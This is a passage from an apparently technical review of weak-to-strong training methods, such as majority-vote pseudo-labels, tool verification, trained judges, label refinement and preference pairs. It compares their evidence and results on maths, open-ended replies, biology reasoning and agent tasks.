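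The reasoning traces contained about four times as many tokens as the final solutions, so the two kinds of fine-tuning differed in the amount of training data as well as its content. This preparation may make self-training more reliable, but all the traces led to verified correct answers, and verification is the kind of supervision that a developer in the weak-to-strong setting is trying to do without.

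### Accuracy can rise while variety falls

An average score can hide some of this damage. *Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2024) had already described this problem as self-improvement reversal. Models trained with methods such as repeated preference optimization scored higher on standard tests, but their outputs became less varied and they did worse on unfamiliar kinds of problems.

Accuracy and variety can move in opposite directions. Suppose that training raises a model's chance of answering one question correctly from 60% to 90% and lowers its chance on another from 30% to 8%. Its average accuracy rises from 45% to 49%, but its chance of finding at least one correct solution to the second question in ten attempts falls from 97% to 57%. The higher average hides this decline, which leaves later rounds of self-training with fewer correct solutions to the second question to learn from.

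The Llama results show that variety is not valuable in itself. A model gains little from keeping many different solutions if their reasoning is faulty. The loss is more serious when the vote rejects correct solutions that the model still occasionally produces.

### Confidence and the supervisor's intention

Even a model that makes no mathematical mistakes can consistently give the wrong response. Suppose a word problem leaves out a number needed to solve it, and the supervisor wants the model to point this out. A model that habitually fills in a plausible number may give the same answer in all ten samples. Its confidence is then 100%, but that measures only how consistently the model answers, not whether the answer is what the supervisor wanted.

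In their 2026 survey of training beyond human supervision, Yang and colleagues (not the group behind the two-stage scheme) argue that human intent remains essential even when people no longer judge each output. It can enter through the objectives, the initial data or independent checks. In the two-stage scheme, it enters mainly through the weak model's solutions. If some of those solutions point out the missing number, the first-stage examples may teach the strong model to do the same. But in the second stage, a confident vote overrides the weak model's solution, which the strong model then learns to reject.

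## What other evidence can catch a confident mistake?

A confidence threshold can't catch a mistake that the strong model makes nearly every time, and training on such mistakes can also make the model worse on other questions. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct trained on its own majority-vote answers to AMC problems and sometimes got worse even on problems where its first majority answer had been correct. The researchers attribute this to repeated reinforcement of wrong majority answers.

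A second source of evidence helps more if it rejects more of the model's mistakes. Suppose 80% of the answers above the threshold are correct and a second check accepts 90% of the correct ones. If it also accepts 20% of the wrong ones, about 95% of the accepted answers are correct (0.72 / (0.72 + 0.04)). If it accepts 80% of the wrong ones because it tends to make the same mistakes as the model, only about 82% are correct. The first-stage agreement filter also misses mistakes when two models give the same wrong answer.

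A check can recover the correct answer only if the model has sampled it. *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the model's own majority-vote answers to 370 MATH questions. After 15 updates, a vote over 32 samples was right on 82% of the questions, and at least one sample was right on 93%. On about 11% of the questions, the model had written a correct solution that lost the vote. On the remaining 7%, no sample was correct, so a check could at best have rejected the wrong answer.

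### Checking answers by running code

Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, add code execution to TTRL, the method that takes a new vote at every training step. For each question:

1. The model in training writes 64 solutions.
2. A second language model, the verifier, reads the question and one solution, then writes a short Python program to compute the answer. Its instructions are to recompute the answer from the question if it can, and not to assume that the solution is correct.
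3. A Python interpreter runs the program. If the output matches the solution's final answer, the solution counts as verified.
4. Each verified solution gets five votes and every other solution gets one. The answer with the most votes becomes the pseudo-label.

Suppose 40 samples give the wrong answer to the roommates problem, 15, and 24 give the correct answer, 25. If the check verifies 4 of the wrong solutions and 12 of the correct ones, and each verified solution counts as five votes, then 15 gets 36 + 4 × 5 = 56 votes and 25 wins with 12 + 12 × 5 = 72.

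Giving each verified solution five votes can't overturn every false majority. With only two competing answers, even with a perfect verifier, the correct answer wins only if it appears in more than a sixth of the samples, or at least 11 of 64. A mistake that the model makes 90% of the time would still win. A larger weight would lower this threshold, but Liao and colleagues got worse results when verified solutions had ten votes, or when only verified solutions counted. They think that relying so heavily on a few verified solutions makes training too sensitive to the verifier's errors.

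They also found that the unweighted majority was wrong much more often on harder problems. The vote was wrong on 18% of questions in the MATH run described above, while most of the first votes on AIME were wrong in the original TTRL experiments, which used a different model. A check should therefore have more to correct on hard problems. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in percent.

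| Test | Before training | Majority vote | With tool verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 7.7 | 15.8 | 20.8 |
| AMC | 28.6 | 48.9 | 50.9 |
| MATH (500 questions) | 32.7 | 73.0 | 74.6 |

The largest gain was on AIME, where five points is only one and a half problems. Within MATH, verification added 0.2 points on levels 1 and 2 and 2.0 to 2.3 points on the three harder levels. All five models that Liao and colleagues trained improved on all three tests, with average gains of 1.5 to 2.9 points. Many of these gains are smaller than the variation between runs, so their consistency is better evidence than the size of any single gain.

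The rewards do not use gold answers. However, Liao and colleagues compared several vote weights on the same tests and chose the best one for the scores in the table, so gold answers may have influenced that choice.

About half of the AIME gain came without the interpreter. A verifier the same size as the model in training raised accuracy from 15.8% to 18.3% without running any code, and to 20.8% when the code was run. The interpreter makes the arithmetic reliable, but the verifier can still misread the question. If it also overlooks the word "twice", its program will add ten and five and print 15.

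A very weak verifier can make the trained model worse. One with half a billion parameters often copied the solution's answer into a program that only printed it, so wrong answers passed too. A model of the same size scored 32.0% on MATH when trained with this verifier, compared with 34.6% when trained on plain votes.

### A judge trained on gold answers to other questions

Shen and colleagues train a separate language model, which they call a rectifier, to judge solutions. Training the rectifier requires gold answers, but not for the questions the strong model later trains on. For the MATH experiments, they set aside 130 of 500 questions to develop the rectifier and use the other 370 for the strong model.

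The judge reads a question and a solution, writes a short justification and gives a score *s* from 0 to 9. With *p* = *s*/9, and *c* equal to 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, its training reward is

R = 1 − 2(*p* − *c*)²

minus a small penalty if the justification contradicts the score. A score of 9 earns 1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one.

A judge trained this way could do well by learning to recognize popular answers. In one set of 3,648 training solutions, labeling every majority answer correct and every minority answer wrong would have been right 84% of the time. Shen and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the solutions this rule would misjudge. Only 153 of the solutions were correct minority answers, and each counted about 32 times as much as a correct majority answer.

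After this training, the judge stays fixed. During the strong model's training, the judge checks a solution that gives the most common answer. If the solution scores at least 5, its answer becomes the pseudo-label. Otherwise, the judge checks a solution that gives the second most common answer in the same way. If it rejects both, no solution to that question earns a reward. Unlike a confidence threshold, this procedure can replace a confident but wrong majority answer with a correct minority one.

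Shen and colleagues applied both kinds of reward to the same 92,160 solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The judge reduced the number of wrong rewards from 5,100 to 3,365. It removed 73% of the cases in which a wrong solution earned a reward, but it also increased the number of correct solutions that went unrewarded. The strong model's final accuracy was only 0.84 points higher than after training on votes, or about three of the 370 questions. The votes had already produced the right reward for more than 95% of solutions late in training, which left little to correct.

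Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct benefited much more from the judge. When it trained on majority votes, 29% of the rewarded solutions were wrong, compared with 3% when it trained with the judge. Part of that difference arose because training with the judge produced a better model. That model answered 73.6% of questions correctly in a single attempt, while the model trained on votes produced a correct solution for only 67.0% of questions even with 32 attempts at each.

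Some of the other tests were very small. On 40 AMC problems, Qwen3-1.7B gained 3.3, 5.8 and 4.8 points over voting in three separate training runs. Because the gain was repeated, it is less likely to be due to chance in training, but 40 problems is still a small sample. All these scores also come from questions the model had trained on, although it never received their answers.

The gold answers seem to matter. In one comparison, the judge accepted 52% of wrong answers before its own training and 18% afterwards. On AIME, Qwen3-1.7B scored 19.0% with an untrained judge and 21.5% with a trained judge of the same size, compared with 20.2% with plain voting.

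Having gold answers makes the problem easier than the one two-stage weak-to-strong schemes address. A developer with 130 gold answers could also train the strong model on them directly, and in experiments by Shao and colleagues, training on even one produced a large gain. Comparing the two methods would show whether training a judge is the better use of the answers.

### Reading the weak model's activations

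The filter in *Trust Functions* is also trained on gold answers, but it scores the weak model's answers before they reach the strong model. Its small network rates how likely each answer is to be correct, using the weak model's last-layer activations (the numbers the model computes as it writes) at the final word or word fragment. The strong model then trains only on the highest-rated answers.

The network trains on one benchmark with gold answers, then scores answers on other benchmarks without them. For general knowledge, the researchers trained it on MMLU and applied it to five other multiple-choice benchmarks. It scored a correct answer higher than a wrong one 92% of the time, and 98% of the answers the filter kept were correct.

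The table shows how different ways of choosing the weak answers affected OLMo2-13B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its supervisor, OLMo2-1B, was 43.1% accurate. Recovery is again measured from OLMo2-13B's own starting score.

| Training answers | Accuracy (%) | Recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 73.8 | 0 |
| Random weak answers | 74.7 | 12 |
| Weak answers with the highest probability | 75.1 | 18 |
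| Answers on which two weak models agree | 76.7 | 39 |
| Weak answers chosen by a public reward model | 78.4 | 62 |
| Weak answers chosen by the trained network | 80.9 | 96 |
| Gold answers | 81.2 | 100 |

The weak model's activations evidently contain information about its mistakes that its output probabilities do not. Agreement between two weak models was also a much poorer filter here, perhaps because wrong answers can easily match on multiple-choice questions. The filter's advantage was smaller for Qwen3-14B, which scored 86.0% with random weak answers, 87.1% with the filter and 87.0% with gold answers.

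The filter's benefit was also smaller on mathematics. The researchers trained the network on MATH, used it to select Qwen3-1.7B's answers to olympiad problems, and trained Qwen3-4B on the selected answers with reinforcement learning. About 69% of those answers were correct. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on AIME rose from 10.9% to 22.0%, compared with 19.6% for randomly selected weak answers and 22.9% for gold answers. Training on randomly selected answers therefore raised accuracy by 8.7 points, and the filter added another 2.4.

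This approach requires a labelled benchmark with a similar task, because the network became less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. It can only discard the weak model's answers, so it doesn't check the strong model's confident majority answers in the second stage. A developer could train a similar network on the strong model's activations, but that network would depend on the strong model's own representation of the problem.

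### Replacing poor demonstrations instead of training on pairs

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, ask how best to use an unreliable judge. In their main experiments, a small model fine-tuned on gold solutions writes the demonstrations for a larger model. A second copy of the small model learns to choose the better of two solutions. DPO uses these choices to change the larger model, whereas iterative label refinement uses them to change its training data. Each round has five steps:

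1. Split the training questions and their current solutions into two halves.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the larger model on each half.
3. Have each copy write new solutions to the questions in the other half.
4. Have the judge compare each new solution with the current one, and replace the current one if the judge prefers the new one. At most 15% of the solutions can change in a round, starting with those on which the judge is most confident.
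5. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original larger model on the whole updated set.

The split matters because a model tends to reproduce the mistakes in solutions it trained on. If one copy learns from its half of the data to answer 15 to the roommates problem, the other copy has not seen that solution and has a better chance of writing 25.

An unreliable judge can still improve the data. Write *a* for the share of questions on which the current solution is right and the new one wrong, *b* for the share on which it is the other way round, and *q* for the probability that the judge picks the right one. Ignoring the 15% limit, the accuracy of the data changes by

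*q*·*b* − (1 − *q*)·*a*

If *a* is 10%, *b* is 20% and *q* is 70%, the data improve by 14 − 3 = 11 percentage points. Accepting every new solution would improve them by 10 points, so by this count the judge adds only 1 point. But when Ye and colleagues replaced solutions without any comparison, the model got worse. They suspect model collapse, the deterioration that can occur when models train on uncurated model output.

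The comparison covered GSM8K, writing database queries and following instructions safely. The models were Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B, with a smaller model always supervising a larger one. In all four combinations tested, label refinement improved the larger model more than DPO did. DPO brought little or no improvement over the initial fine-tuning and sometimes made the model worse.

With a judge that always picked the correct solution, DPO did improve the GSM8K model, even after fine-tuning on unreliable demonstrations. The faulty comparisons were therefore a large part of the problem. Ye and colleagues trace the failure to the constant β in the DPO loss, which controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. A small β worked best with a reliable judge because it allowed large changes. When the judge was unreliable, a small β led the model to learn the judge's errors,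 while a β large enough to prevent this also kept the model from unlearning the mistakes it had picked up from the demonstrations.

Ye and colleagues then replaced the small model with people, who had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and 30 to 60 seconds to make each comparison. One person, asked to explain a random forest (a machine-learning method), described an unmapped woodland. After another round of comparison, the model's correct explanation replaced this answer. Label refinement again beat DPO. The results most resembled the simulations with a reliable judge, so the comparisons were probably not very hard, even with the time limit.

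The second stage of Yang and colleagues' scheme uses the strong model's vote to label its pairs, an important difference from the weak judge used here. Still, learning too much from faulty pairs, along with the missing supervised term, could help explain why DPO lowered accuracy on MATH. If so, a larger β should reduce the drop in accuracy without producing much of a gain.

A developer could instead use the strong model's vote to choose which solutions to replace, then fine-tune a fresh copy of the model. The second stage of Shi and colleagues' scheme does something similar for the discarded questions, and its gains on MATH were small. Giving up preference pairs is also not always better. When Pang and colleagues sorted pairs by gold answers, DPO with a supervised term clearly beat fine-tuning on the preferred solutions alone. Ye and colleagues did not test such a term, so their results are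 evidence against plain DPO on unreliable pairs more than against preference optimization in general.

### Does the second source share the strong model's errors?

The table compares the methods by how their second source could come to accept the strong model's mistakes.

| Method | Second source | Gold answers | How it could share the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool verification (Liao and colleagues) | A program written by a language model | None in the rewards | The verifier misreads the question in the same way or copies the solution |
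| TRUER (Shen and colleagues) | A trained judge | Yes, for other questions | The judge has similar training or ability |
| *Trust Functions* | The weak model's activations | Yes, for another benchmark | Both models find the same wrong answer convincing |
| Label refinement (Ye and colleagues) | A small model's or a person's comparisons | Yes, to train the small model; none from the human workers | The strong model learned its errors from the same supervisor |

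Code execution provides the most independent check on arithmetic, because an interpreter does not make multiplication mistakes. For misreadings, it is only as independent as the model that writes the program. Label refinement may miss mistakes that the strong model learned from the small model's solutions, because a small model that overlooks "twice" when it writes solutions may also prefer solutions that overlook it. The small model is more likely to catch mistakes from the strong model's own pretraining, if it understands the question well enough.

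The results with the trained judge suggest that the effects of a judge's independence and its ability are hard to separate. Qwen3-1.7B gained 1.0 point on AMC from a judge of its own size and 3.3 points from one with 4 billion parameters. On AIME, the gains were 1.3 and 4.6 points. The judges also differed in their training, but the larger one may simply have been better at mathematics. Llama's large improvement also came with a judge from another model family, which could have helped because it made different errors or because it was more skilled. A more capable judge is unavailable when nobody can reliably supervise the strong model.

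A method can also beat plain voting without using evidence independent of the strong model. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) weights each vote by how certain the strong model was of the words in its solution, averaged over the steps. It also divides the samples into groups that can have different pseudo-labels, which encourages variety. All of this evidence comes from the strong model, yet Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained an average of 4.2 points over plain voting on AIME 2024, AMC and MATH, compared with 2.9 points from tool verification in the experiments by Liao and colleagues. However, the method lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's MATH score from 62.9% to 61.7%.

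Comparisons between papers are unreliable for gains as small as the 1.7 points that tool verification added for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), plain voting raised this model's MATH score from 43.9% to 52.1%. Liao and colleagues report the same starting score but 61.6% after voting, a difference of 9.5 points between two versions of the baseline.

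A direct test would count how often the second source accepts the strong model's confident wrong answers. This needs gold answers, but only for an audit. The nearest available figure is the 18% acceptance rate for TRUER's trained judge. If that figure includes wrong answers that only a few samples gave, the rate for confident mistakes could be higher, because other models may also be prone to an error that one model makes in nearly every sample.

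## How are pairs chosen when there is no final answer to compare?

Voting compares final answers, and open-ended replies have none. Suppose someone asks a model whether Bali is worth visiting. Ten sampled replies may all say yes while differing in accuracy and usefulness, so grouping them by "yes" would put the best replies in the same group as the worst. Grouping them by exact wording would put each reply in its own group, so each would get a confidence of 10% regardless of its quality.

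A single reasoning step has no final answer to compare. The whole chain's answer is a poor guide to whether a step is correct, because a faulty chain often gets a yes-or-no question right by luck. Agents, which are models that act in a software environment, pose a similar problem because they can reach the same goal by many routes, and their most common sequence of actions may fail. Methods for these tasks therefore choose pairs using other evidence, such as the probability a model assigns to a reply, agreement among several labellers, or a score from the environment.

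### Weak and strong models that exchange replies

Lyu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *MACPO*, trained models to give helpful and harmless replies. Three weak models with seven or eight billion parameters supervised Llama2-70b, which had first trained on replies from one of them. The method then runs for three rounds:

1. Each weak model replies to every training question.
2. The strong model computes the perplexity of the three replies, and the one with the lowest perplexity becomes the preferred reply.
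3. A "negative" copy of the strong model, trained to write bad replies, provides the rejected reply.
4. The strong model trains on the pairs, using DPO with a supervised term.
5. Each weak model trains in the same way. It prefers the updated strong model's replies and rejects those of its own negative copy.

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity(y|x) = 1 / P(y|x)

where P(y|x) is the length-adjusted probability from the ORPO loss. If the strong model gives the words of one reply an average probability of 0.5 and those of another 0.25, the perplexities are 2 and 4, and it keeps the first.

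This is the only step that selects data using the strong model's own scores, and low perplexity is weak evidence of quality. A vague stock reply could have a lower perplexity than a specific and helpful one. Choosing the least surprising of three replies also favours the one closest to what the strong model would have written, which is in tension with the method's premise that a model learns most from good replies it would not have written and bad replies it would have. None of the paper's three ablations (runs with one part removed) replaces the perplexity rule, so its contribution is unknown. With only one weak model, there is nothing to choose between, so the method skips this step.

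The outside supervision comes from human annotators, who had compared pairs of replies in each dataset. The weak models trained on the preferred replies from half of the data, and their negative copies trained on the rejected ones. A negative weak model then wrote replies, and training on them turned a copy of the strong model into its negative version.

An independent reward model scored the results from 0 to 100. Averaged over three test sets, Llama2-70b scored 49.4 after ordinary fine-tuning on weak replies. It scored 59.5, 67.4 and 67.9 after one, two and three rounds of MACPO, so nearly all of the gain came in the first two. A method in which the strong model graded its own replies scored 56.6 at best.

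GPT-4o and human raters also compared replies to 100 questions from each test set. On the three sets, the human raters preferred MACPO's replies on 80, 66 and 56 questions and the self-grading method's on 11, 19 and 16. Length may explain part of these large margins. GPT-4o was instructed to consider the level of detail when judging helpfulness, and in a published example about Bali, MACPO's reply is at least twice as long as any other.

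The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is also uneven, because MACPO learns from the replies that annotators rejected, through its negative copies, while the baseline doesn't use them. When Lyu and colleagues took the rejected replies in the training pairs from the negative weak models instead of the strong model's negative copy, performance fell substantially. This supports their view that a model benefits most from rejecting its own kind of mistake. But that version still depended on human-labelled bad replies, so it doesn't show how well the method would do without them.

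Other ablations resemble the findings on self-training. When the strong model's own replies were used as the preferred ones, its scores began to fall in the second round. With one weak model, the strong model's scores fell after the second round on all three datasets. With three weak models, its scores kept rising, which Lyu and colleagues attribute to the greater variety of replies. Freezing the weak models after their initial training also lowered the strong model's scores, so part of its later improvement came from the weak models getting better.

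### Amplifying what preference training changed

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) compares two versions of the same weak model, one from before preference training and one from after it. The difference between them shows which words the training made more likely. The method exaggerates this difference while it writes a reply, a technique called contrastive decoding. At each position, every candidate word or word fragment *w* gets the score

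g(*w*) = (1 − α) · log [π_after(*w*) / π_before(*w*)] + α · log π_after(*w*)

where the π terms are the probabilities that the two versions give to *w* after the text so far. The method picks the candidate with the highest score. At α = 1 this is ordinary decoding with the trained version, and a lower α gives more weight to the change. The experiments used 0.5 for the Qwen weak model and 0.4 for the Llama one.

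Suppose one word has a probability of 0.5 in both versions, while another rises from 0.1 to 0.3. Ordinary decoding picks the first word. At α = 0.5, the first scores −0.35 and the second −0.05, so contrastive decoding picks the second. This scoring could also pick a rare word just because its probability rose from almost nothing to very little. To prevent this, the method drops any word whose probability in the trained version is less than a tenth of the most likely word's.

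The log ratio is the score used in DPO, apart from the constant β. Contrastive decoding therefore favors replies that score highly under the weak model's preference training. The strong model is first fine-tuned on these replies. It then writes its own reply to each question, and DPO trains it to prefer the contrastive reply to its own.

Here the weak model's reply is always preferred to the strong model's, whereas in Yang and colleagues' maths pairs the weak solution was mostly rejected. No vote or judge checks which reply is better. The paper argues that contrastive replies score higher on average than the strong model's, but that score is the weak models' own log ratio. On any question where the strong model wrote the better reply, the pair would train it to prefer the worse one.

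The researchers used an outside reward model, ArmoRM, one step earlier to train the weak model, although the paper presents the method as needing no human feedback or explicit reward model. They sampled five replies per prompt, had ArmoRM rank them, and ran DPO on the best and worst. The preference information that the weak model passes on therefore comes from ArmoRM, which is built on Llama 3 8B and is as large as the strong models.

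The table shows average win rates (%) on two sets of open-ended instructions, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. GPT-4 judged each reply against one from a reference version of GPT-4. The weak models had three billion parameters and came from the same family as the strong model.

| Strong model | Before training | Trained on ordinary weak replies | Trained on contrastive replies | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
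| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.2 | 35.9 | 48.0 | 52.7 |
| Llama3-8B | 26.5 | 27.2 | 36.7 | 41.6 |

Contrastive decoding accounts for most of the gain, since ordinary replies from the same weak model added less than one point. The method also worked across model families, with averages of 51.7 when a Llama model supervised Qwen and 42.8 when a Qwen model supervised Llama. GPT-5 gave lower scores than GPT-4 but ranked the methods in the same order. Human judgments of a tenth of the replies produced the same ranking.

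The "weak" supervisors here were smaller than their students but scored higher. After DPO with the reward model's rankings, the three-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 37.8, compared with 35.2 for the larger model it was about to supervise. The smaller Llama model, at about 30, also scored higher than its student. The results therefore show that preference training transfers well from a small model to a larger one, but they provide little evidence about supervisors that are worse at the task than their students.

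Length again explains some of the improvement. Qwen2.5-7B's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 21.7 points, while its length-corrected win rate rose by 10.7. Both are real gains in the judge's preference, but mathematical ability hardly changed. Accuracy on GSM8K went from 80.4% to 80.2% for Qwen and from 75.3% to 75.7% for Llama.

### Two kinds of agreement about a reasoning step

In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) train a process reward model, which scores each step of a chain of reasoning. The questions are about the effects of switching off a gene, such as whether suppressing ABCF1 in a line of liver cells changes the activity of another gene, ARCN1. A model can easily guess the right answer while describing a biological pathway that does not exist, and checking the steps would require an expert.

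Automatic labellers replace the expert. Qwen3-32B judges every step three times, with different background material each time. Three smaller models each continue the reasoning from that step several times, and each labels the step correct if more than half of its continuations reach the gold answer. The majority of the six labels becomes the step's pseudo-label.

Two measures then estimate how far to trust it. Self-consensus is the agreement among the labels for a single step:

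SC = 1 − variance of the labels

Correct steps are labelled 1 and incorrect ones 0. Six identical labels give an SC of 1, a five-to-one split gives 0.86, and an even split gives 0.75. A step's neighbourhood-consensus is the average SC of the 20 steps most similar to it in meaning. In one version, the neighbours must also involve similar genes, because two steps can have similar wording but describe unrelated biology.

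Neighbourhood-consensus can be high even when neighbouring steps have different labels. If the labellers unanimously accept ten neighbours and unanimously reject the other ten, the score is at its maximum. This matters because the paper's theory, which extends Lang and colleagues' argument about correct labels on neighbouring questions, assumes that neighbours share a true label. That assumption can fail. For example, the statements that a gene raises or lowers another gene's activity are close in wording and involve the same genes, but at most one is true.

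Setting a threshold for each measure divides the steps into four classes:

| | Neighbours' labels mostly agree | Neighbours' labels often conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **The step's own labels agree** | P1 | P2 |
| **The step's own labels conflict** | P3 | P4 |

When Chan and colleagues choose whole chains of reasoning, they aim for a quarter of the steps in each class. If the chains chosen so far contain 40% P1 steps and only 10% P4 steps, they next choose the chain with the highest share of P4 steps. This filter is unusual because it deliberately includes disputed labels to avoid a set made up of easy steps. They can also mask a class within the chosen chains so that its labels do not affect training.

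They tested the resulting models on a cell line absent from the training data. A separate model wrote eight chains of reasoning for each question, and the process reward model picked the one whose steps it scored highest. A majority vote over final answers reached an F1 of 55.6, while selection by step scores reached 64.0 after training on all 351,000 chains. F1 combines the share of real effects a model finds with the share of its claimed effects that are real. Judging the steps can therefore work considerably better than counting final answers, even when those answers are available.

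Training on 100,000 balanced chains gave a score of about 64.5, roughly half a point above the full set. That gap is too small to show that the smaller set is better, but matching the full set with under a third of the data is useful. The match may be due to careful selection, or 100,000 chains may have been enough however they were chosen. Training on a random subset of the same size would test this. When another model wrote the chains, the full set scored 70.6 and the two balanced sets scored 68.4 and 69.7. On a different biological task, the balanced sets scored about 1.5 points higher than the full set.

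When the other labels were masked, the model reached an F1 close to 64 using only P1 labels, which were about 62% of the total. P3 labels did poorly alone but improved the result when added to P1. This suggests that a disputed step can still be informative if the model has reliable examples of similar steps.

Only the labellers' agreement determines which chains and labels to use. The strong model has no part in this selection, although the process reward model starts from Qwen3-4B, which also wrote the training chains. All six labellers rely on the gold final answer, and Qwen3-32B is eight times as large as the model it supervises. The evidence therefore concerns choosing among noisy labels from well-informed sources. A fully weak-to-strong version would have to hide the gold answers and use smaller judges, whose agreement might be much less reliable.

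### Learning where a failed run went wrong

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) build pairs for agents from a weak model's successful and failed runs. (This is not the group that developed iterative label refinement.) They use three text environments: WebShop (simulated online shopping), ScienceWorld (elementary science experiments) and AlfWorld (household tasks). The weak model, Llama2-7B, first trains on expert demonstrations and then attempts each training task several times. WebShop and ScienceWorld score each attempt from 0 to 1, while AlfWorld records only success or failure.

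The method merges the attempts at a task into a tree. Two runs share a branch while they take exactly the same actions in similar situations, and they split at the first difference. For example, two runs shopping for a concealer for sensitive skin under 40 dollars might enter the same search, but then one opens a suitable product and the other opens one that costs too much. If the first run ends with a higher score, its continuation after the split becomes the preferred half of a pair, and the other run's continuation becomes the rejected half. Because the two runs are identical before the split, DPO training can focus on the choice that led to the different scores. Two runs paired at random might differ in every action, and most of those differences would be irrelevant.

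A second version of the method has no rejected runs. It searches the tree for a good path and has the strong model imitate it. At each split, the search favours the branch with the highest value of

*r*/*c* + γ · √(ln *C* / *c*)

where *r* is the total score collected through the branch, *c* the number of visits to it, *C* the overall visit count and γ a constant. The first term is the branch's average score, and the second is larger for branches that the search has seldom tried. With γ = 1, a branch averaging 0.5 after two visits gets 1.61 and one averaging 0.6 after ten visits gets 1.10, so the search returns to the less explored one. When it ends, the path with the best average at each split becomes the training example.

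The search uses only attempts the weak model has already made. Runs merge only while their actions are identical, so each full path in the tree repeats the actions of one of those runs. The search in effect picks a good run for each task, much as STaR keeps the solutions that reach the gold answer. A simple control would be to imitate the highest-scoring weak run directly.

The table gives the average score on test tasks, multiplied by 100. The strong model is Llama2-13B.

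| Model and training | WebShop | ScienceWorld | AlfWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, expert demonstrations | 47.1 | 41.2 | 44.8 |
| Strong model, expert demonstrations | 51.0 | 53.6 | 51.5 |
| The same, then DPO on its own scored runs | 52.0 | 54.9 | 53.7 |
| Strong model, pairs from the weak model's tree | 53.2 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| Strong model, best paths from the weak model's tree | 56.9 | 58.2 | 57.5 |
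| Strong model, DPO with demonstrations preferred to its own runs | 58.3 | 56.9 | 59.0 |

Models trained on tree pairs scored 1.8 to 4.5 points higher than models trained on expert demonstrations, and models trained to imitate the best paths scored 4.6 to 6.0 points higher. Some percentages in the paper's text do not match these scores. Ye and colleagues report that both advantages were statistically significant over five runs. Qwen models and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model also improved, although the gain from tree pairs was sometimes below one point.

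Whether the tree structure matters is less certain. On AlfWorld, Llama3-8B scored 59.7 after expert demonstrations, 60.4 with randomly matched pairs of runs and 61.9 with tree pairs. The test has 134 tasks, so tree pairs beat random ones by about two tasks. The path search was also sensitive to its settings. On ScienceWorld it scored 58.2 with six runs per task but 54.9 with seven, a drop larger than many of the gains in the table.

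The paper proves that training on tree pairs can make the strong model better than its demonstration-trained version, but the proof assumes that the model can reach a better policy and that fitting the pairs moves it closer to that policy, which is much of what the experiments need to show. The paper also gives the DPO reference model as the fine-tuned weak model in one place and the fine-tuned strong model in another, so it is unclear whether the strong model had been trained on the demonstrations before it trained on weak runs.

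In either case, these experiments test outside feedback rather than self-filtering. The environment provides information that a developer without gold answers lacks, namely how well each run went, and the strong model's outputs and scores play no part in choosing the pairs. The weak model's failures would be much harder to use if the strong model had to identify them itself, without such reliable feedback.

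An experiment on self-filtering could keep the same environments but hide their scores during training. The strong model would read two runs that split at the same point and choose the continuation it prefers. Researchers could then use the hidden scores to check how often it chose the failed continuation and whether its mistakes were concentrated in particular kinds of task.
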